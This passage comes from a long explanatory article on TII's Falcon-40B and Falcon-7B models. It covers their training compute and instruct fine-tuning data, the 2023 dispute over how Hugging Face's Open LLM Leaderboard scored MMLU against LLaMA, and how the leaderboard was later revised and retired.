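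TII therefore split each layer across the eight chips in a machine, where connections are fast, and spread the 60 layers over four machines, so one copy of the model occupied 32 chips. Twelve copies ran in parallel on different text, using 384 chips in total. TII also divided the optimiser's data among the copies instead of storing all of it in each, which cut the memory per parameter to 4 + 16/12, or about 5.3 bytes. A copy then needed about 215 GB, less than 7 GB per chip, which left the rest of each chip's memory free for intermediate results.

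The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. If it is too low, training is inefficient, and if it is too high, the model's error can suddenly jump. TII tried several rates on the first 500 million tokens and kept the one with the lowest error. In a small trial, this method picked the rate that did best over a full run, but Almazrouei and colleagues later thought it had led them to set the rates too high. They reported nine sudden jumps in error in the 40B run. Each time, they went back to a saved version from before the jump and skipped a billion tokens of text. The skipped text made up less than 1 per cent of the data in total.

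Towards the end, TII staff could talk to the model through a bot in the messaging program Slack. In *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, an article written with Amazon staff, Almazrouei described this as a way to get realistic feedback on quality but reported no findings.

### Checking the compute

Training took 2,800 petaflop/s-days of compute for Falcon-40B and 730 for Falcon-7B, according to Almazrouei and colleagues. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine completes in a day at 10^15 operations a second.

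Readers can check these figures by estimating the number of training operations as 6 × parameters × tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the 6. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys, which usually add less than 10 per cent.

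Multiplying 6 by Falcon-40B's 40 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens gives 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or about 2,780 petaflop/s-days. The same calculation for Falcon-7B gives 6.3 × 10^22 operations, or 729 petaflop/s-days. These results are so close to TII's own figures that TII probably used the same rule, in which case the match confirms only that it did the arithmetic correctly.

The hardware provides a more independent check on the operation count. For 384 chips to do 2.4 × 10^23 operations in 60 days, each would have to average about 120 trillion a second. Almazrouei reported 166 trillion per chip in an early test on a larger model, so an average of 120 trillion is plausible for a run with interruptions, especially as TII added chips during training.

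TII made its best-known claim about compute in its March 2023 announcement of the model, *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM*. It said that Falcon had used only 75 per cent of the training compute used for GPT-3, 40 per cent of that for DeepMind's Chinchilla and 80 per cent of that for PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, which makes Falcon-40B's share 76 per cent. The figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) put the share at 43 per cent for Chinchilla and 83 per cent for PaLM-62B, so TII rounded all three slightly in its own favour.

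Falcon-40B also has less than a quarter of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on more than three times as much text. Its smaller size means it needs much less compute to run. Developers have since trained models on far more text per parameter. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same rule to estimate that training Qwen3-4B took 8.6 × 10^23 operations, more than three times Falcon-40B's total, for a model a tenth of the size. Almazrouei and colleagues regretted not training the 40B for longer, and recommended at least four trillion tokens for future models.

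### The instruct models

TII put far less work into the instruct models. For the smaller one, TII's *Falcon-7B-Instruct* card lists 250 million tokens of fine-tuning data, about one six-thousandth of what the base model had seen:

- 164 million tokens of conversations from a dataset called Baize
- 62 million tokens of instructions and answers from GPT4All
- 11 million tokens of instructions and answers from GPTeacher
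- 13 million tokens of ordinary web text from RefinedWeb

TII fine-tuned the larger model on less data than the smaller one. According to its *Falcon-40B-Instruct* card, it used 150 million tokens from Baize, mixed with 5 per cent RefinedWeb. TII used 32 chips to fine-tune the smaller model and 64 for the larger.

Most of this text came from OpenAI's models. ChatGPT wrote both sides of each conversation in Baize, and GPT4All and GPTeacher also consist largely of answers from OpenAI systems. TII was training on another model's output, a practice it had tried to control in its own first licence.

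Almazrouei and colleagues described the instruct models as "lightly tuned versions" meant to demonstrate what was possible. They did not use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. They suggested that others use it to make the models more helpful and harder to manipulate with hostile prompts. On both model cards, TII advised anyone building their own chatbot to start from the base model instead.

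TII also left safety to whoever deployed the models. It warned on the model cards that they would reproduce stereotypes and biases common online, and told users to develop guardrails, such as filters on requests and answers, before any production use. In the paper, the team "strongly" recommended testing for bias and harm in each intended application, which is sensible because a medical chatbot and a coding assistant carry different risks. But some tests are useful for almost any application, such as checking how readily a model gives dangerous instructions. TII published no such results for either instruct model, so deployers had to do even this basic testing themselves.

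## Testing the claim to first place on the leaderboard

TII's claim that Falcon-40B ranked first among open models depended on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Within about a month of the announcement, Hugging Face found that the way it scored one of the four tests had put Meta's LLaMA at a large disadvantage. After the correction, Falcon-40B ranked below LLaMA.

### How the leaderboard worked

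Hugging Face built the leaderboard because its researchers had found it almost impossible to compare published models. Developers often reported scores without the code to reproduce them, or used whichever prompts suited their model best, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. For the leaderboard, Hugging Face gave every model the same questions in the same order. It used the evaluation harness, EleutherAI's open-source testing program, and ran the tests on spare capacity in its computing cluster.

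The four tests behind the May 2023 ranking were:

- ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, with 25 worked examples in the prompt
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, with 10 examples
- MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 5 examples
- TruthfulQA, a test of whether the model answers truthfully, with no examples

Each test counted for a quarter of the average, so a 4-point error on one test moved a model's overall score by 1 point.

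### The scores in May

TII gave no scores in its press release, but later records let us roughly reconstruct Falcon-40B's leaderboard average. The model card lists corrected leaderboard scores of 61.9 for ARC, 85.3 for HellaSwag, 56.9 for MMLU and 41.7 for TruthfulQA. Under the leaderboard's earlier scoring method, Falcon-40B scored 52.7 on MMLU. If the other three scores stayed the same, its average in May was about 60.4.

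The best clue to LLaMA-65B's score in May is a Hugging Face user discussion, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. One user reran the tests with a newer version of the harness and found that models based on LLaMA gained around 5 points on average. LLaMA-65B rose to 63.7, apparently its average on the four tests, so its score in May was probably 58 or 59, one or two points below Falcon-40B. This fits DeepLearning.AI's article from the time, *Falcon Ascends*, which described Falcon as having "edged out" LLaMA.

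The same user reported that 63.7 was higher than Falcon-40B-Instruct's score. Guanaco-65B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned by researchers at the University of Washington, scored higher still, at 66.8 on the newer harness.

### Why LLaMA's MMLU score looked wrong

Some users doubted the ranking from the start. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Interesting stats*, one wrote that Falcon wasn't nearly as good as LLaMA-65B. Another advised taking the leaderboard "with a grain of salt", because one of their own models, with only 19 million parameters, had beaten half a dozen others.

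The most concrete objection was about MMLU. The leaderboard gave LLaMA-65B 48.8 per cent, about 15 points less than Meta had published. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA, and the researcher Yao Fu ran MMLU himself and found LLaMA ahead, according to Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?*

Hugging Face investigated with help from members of the LLaMA and Falcon teams and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Three widely used programs produced an "MMLU score", but each determined a model's answer differently.

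Suppose the question is "Why is the sky blue?" Option A is "Dust", and option B, the correct one, is "Air scatters blue light more than red light". The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It gives 35 per cent to "Because", 30 per cent to "B", 25 per cent to "A" and 5 per cent each to "C" and "D".

- **Probability of each letter.** The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares only the four letters. B has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the question right.
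- **Letter generated.** HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, checks what the model actually writes. This model would write "Because", so it gets the question wrong.
- **Probability of the whole answer.** The harness compared complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 70 per cent to the rest of answer B once it has written "B", and 95 per cent to the rest of answer A once it has written "A". Answer B then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.70, or 21 per cent, and answer A has 0.25 × 0.95, or about 24 per cent. The harness would record A, which is wrong.

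In general, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Programs usually add up the logarithms instead, which avoids extremely small numbers:

log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(token *t* | question and earlier tokens)

Each extra token can only lower an answer's total log-probability, so long answers are at a disadvantage. Some evaluators compensate by dividing the total by the number of tokens. The worked examples in the prompt also help, because after five answers that begin with an option letter, a model is unlikely to start its own with a word such as "Because".

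Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models, with these results:

| Model | Probability of each letter | Letter generated | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

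Falcon-40B beat both of the larger LLaMA models under the leaderboard's method but lost to both under the other two methods. LLaMA-30B scored 2.6 points higher than Falcon-40B under the original method, despite having fewer parameters.

The leaderboard's method also inflated Falcon-7B's score. The model appeared slightly better than LLaMA-7B, with 35.0 per cent against 34.2. Under the original method it scored 25.4 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options.

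The prompts also differed slightly, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of scoring. For example, the harness left out an opening line that named the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options.

### The tokenization fault and a disputed figure for Falcon

Users had also found a fault in how the harness split questions and answers into tokens, a step it needs to calculate an answer's probability. The fault lowered LLaMA's scores. The user who reported it linked to a fix but couldn't explain why it seemed to affect only LLaMA models. EleutherAI's volunteers dealt with the tokenization fault and the MMLU scoring method in two separate changes to the code.

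The two problems are hard to separate because Hugging Face compared entire programs. The tokenization fault may have caused some of the 14.8-point difference between LLaMA-65B's scores. That would help explain why LLaMA-65B lost so much more than Falcon-40B, which lost 3.1 points. Hugging Face did not offer an explanation.

Some of the criticism of Falcon was also unreliable. One user cited results from Fu's code that gave LLaMA-65B about 63 per cent on MMLU and Falcon-40B only 49. A Hugging Face employee replied that the code was incorrect relative to the original, because it had the models generate answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the options. That difference can't fully explain Falcon's low score, since HELM also has models generate the letter of the answer and gave Falcon-40B 57.1 per cent. But none of Hugging Face's three programs gave Falcon-40B a score close to 49.

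### What the correction did to the ranking

Scoring MMLU with the original method raises LLaMA-65B's result by 14.8 points and Falcon-40B's by 3.1. MMLU is one of four tests in the average, so the models' averages rise by a quarter of those amounts, 3.7 and about 0.8 points. LLaMA-65B therefore gains 2.9 points relative to Falcon-40B. Falcon-40B probably led by only one or two points in May, so the MMLU correction alone was enough to reverse their order.

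Hugging Face updated the harness and retested the models. The corrected scores for LLaMA-65B appear in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, an addition to the card for a copy of the model:

| Test | Falcon-40B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| MMLU | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| Average of the four | 61.4 | 64.2 |

LLaMA-65B leads on every test, so its advantage does not depend on MMLU alone. With its old MMLU score of 48.8 and the corrected scores on the other three tests, it would have averaged 60.5, practically the same as Falcon-40B in May. Its actual average in May was almost certainly further behind Falcon-40B's, so its scores on the other tests were probably too low as well, as one would expect from the tokenization fault.

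Comparing the overall averages on the two model cards, 58.1 for Falcon-40B and 54.6 for LLaMA-65B, can be misleading. Hugging Face had added more tests to the leaderboard by then, and LLaMA's average includes one of them, DROP, while Falcon's does not. LLaMA-65B scored only 5.6 on DROP. On the six tests that both cards cover, LLaMA-65B averages 62.8.

By July 2023, Falcon-40B was behind Meta's new Llama 2-70B and both of the larger original LLaMA models, according to Turing Post's *A Deep Dive Into LLaMA, Falcon, Llama 2* (2023). On the Falcon-40B card, TII still calls the model "the best open-source model currently available" and says it outperforms LLaMA, with the corrected scores further down the same page.

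TII had a better case for the narrower claim that Falcon-40B led the models licensed for commercial use. In June 2023 Falcon-40B-Instruct scored 54.7 per cent on MMLU in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a comparison by LMSYS, a research group that tests chatbots. No other model in the comparison with a licence for commercial use reached 50 per cent.

### How Falcon compared with LLaMA-2

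In their paper that November, Almazrouei and colleagues put Falcon-40B slightly below Meta's LLaMA-2 34B. They attributed the difference to compute, since Meta had used 4,700 petaflop/s-days to train its model, nearly 70 per cent more than TII used for Falcon-40B.

| Test | Falcon-40B | LLaMA-2 34B |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| HellaSwag | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 76.0 | 76.7 |
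| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| ARC, harder questions | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| ARC, easier questions | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 61.2 | 58.2 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 62.6 |

The averages of these eight scores are almost identical, at about 72.5. But TII took LLaMA-2's results from Meta's paper and ran Falcon's tests itself, so the conditions may have differed. They could make a large difference on OpenBookQA, where TII listed the answer options in Falcon's prompt. Without the list, Falcon-40B scored 48.0, far below LLaMA-2 34B.

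The effect of listing the options also depended on the model's size. On the harder ARC questions, listing them raised Falcon-40B's score from 56.7 to 62.1 and Falcon 180B's from 63.7 to 83.5, but cut Falcon-7B's from 44.5 to 27.4. A developer could make a small model look much better or worse just by changing the prompt.

TII considered its comparison with older models the fairest because it evaluated all of them with the harness, using identical prompts and scoring. In that comparison, Falcon-40B beat GPT-3 on a set of six language tasks despite being trained with less compute.

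Both Falcon models were weak on MMLU, which the team blamed on their web-heavy training text. In TII's own test, Falcon-7B scored 28.0 per cent, barely above chance, while LLaMA-2 7B scored 45.3. Falcon-7B did slightly better than LLaMA-2 7B on PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.3 against 78.8. Its single key-value head may have lowered its scores, but that would not obviously affect MMLU more than other tests.

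### Good scores and good conversation

The four leaderboard tests measured whether a model could pick the right answer. Chatbot users also care whether a model follows instructions and writes well, and TII found that standard tests could be a poor guide to these qualities.

Almazrouei and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Falcon-40B on different datasets and tested them on SuperGLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tasks. They also had 15 people rate the versions' answers to 250 prompts without knowing which version had produced each one. The version trained on FLAN, a large collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions, did best on SuperGLUE, but the raters liked it least. Training on instructions and answers generated by other language models improved SuperGLUE scores less, but the raters liked the results much more.

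This experiment compared Falcon only with other versions of itself and a few baselines, so it can't show whether people preferred Falcon to LLaMA. LMSYS provided some evidence on that in June 2023 with MT-Bench, a test in which each chatbot answered 80 questions and a follow-up to each, and GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10.

Falcon-40B-Instruct scored 5.17. Guanaco-65B scored 6.41, and Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model with a third of Falcon's parameters, scored 6.39. Falcon-40B-Instruct averaged 5.81 on the opening questions and 4.53 on the follow-up questions.

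LMSYS warned that judges such as GPT-4 may favour long answers or answers similar to their own, although GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other. MT-Bench scores also depend heavily on fine-tuning, which is a bigger problem for comparing Falcon with LLaMA. LLaMA-13B scored only 2.61 without fine-tuning, less than half of Vicuna-13B's score. TII had fine-tuned Falcon-40B only lightly, so its low score is better evidence about the instruct model than about the base model.

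### Whether such leaderboards are useful

By September 2023, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis was accusing Hugging Face of harming open-source AI. It argued that the leaderboard encouraged people to build models that scored well but were "useless for real usage". An early contributor to the project, who acknowledged being biased, replied in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*.

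The main argument in the reply was that the leaderboard helped people find models. Hugging Face hosts so many that a good one from an unknown team might otherwise go unnoticed, and small companies can't afford to test them all. A high rank gave them a reason to try a model on their own task. Hugging Face also published the detailed results, so users could look for suspicious scores and report models trained on the test questions.

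The dispute over Falcon supports this defence to some extent. Outsiders found the problem because the leaderboard used public code and tested a model whose developer had already published a score. If TII had published only its own MMLU figure, it would have been much harder to tell whether the comparison with LLaMA was fair.

The contributor was more critical of developers who treated a narrow lead as proof that their model was the best, citing Falcon 180B, which TII had just promoted in this way. Falcon 180B was "just ahead" of Llama 2 on the leaderboard that month, according to The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023). The same criticism applies to TII's announcement of May 2023, which presented a lead of a point or two as domination and called Hugging Face the world's "definitive independent verifier" of AI models.

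The leaderboard also had technical problems that better publicity would not have solved. By June 2024, the best models had reached human level on several of the tests, and some developers had fine-tuned models on data that included test questions. Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones and began adjusting scores so that random guessing would earn zero. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

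A second scoring error became known in February 2025. The program that marked a mathematics test had been rejecting some correct answers because of their formatting. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions and that some models moved more than 200 places.

### The leaderboard and the models today

Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. An employee, burtenshaw, announced that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended more specialised leaderboards run by other groups. One user objected that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models with everyone else's. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

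Newer models far outperform Falcon-40B. As of December 2026, Epoch AI ranks it 229th of the 248 models on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. It scores 91, while the leading models score above 170. Falcon-7B ranks 240th, with a score of 74.

The index also puts LLaMA, Meta's model of February 2023, well ahead of Falcon-40B, with a score of 102. The two are close on tests of everyday reasoning, but LLaMA is far ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 54 per cent against 34. Epoch AI ranks Falcon-40B fourth among the ten models it tracks that were available when Falcon-40B was released, including closed ones such as GPT-4.

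Falcon-7B is still downloaded often. In June 2026 the counter on TII's page for the model showed 371,627 downloads in the previous month. In July the counter for Falcon-7B-Instruct showed 27,187. Someone who wanted a chatbot would normally choose the instruct model, so most of the base model's downloads probably come from researchers, developers who fine-tune it, and automated software tests that download it repeatedly.
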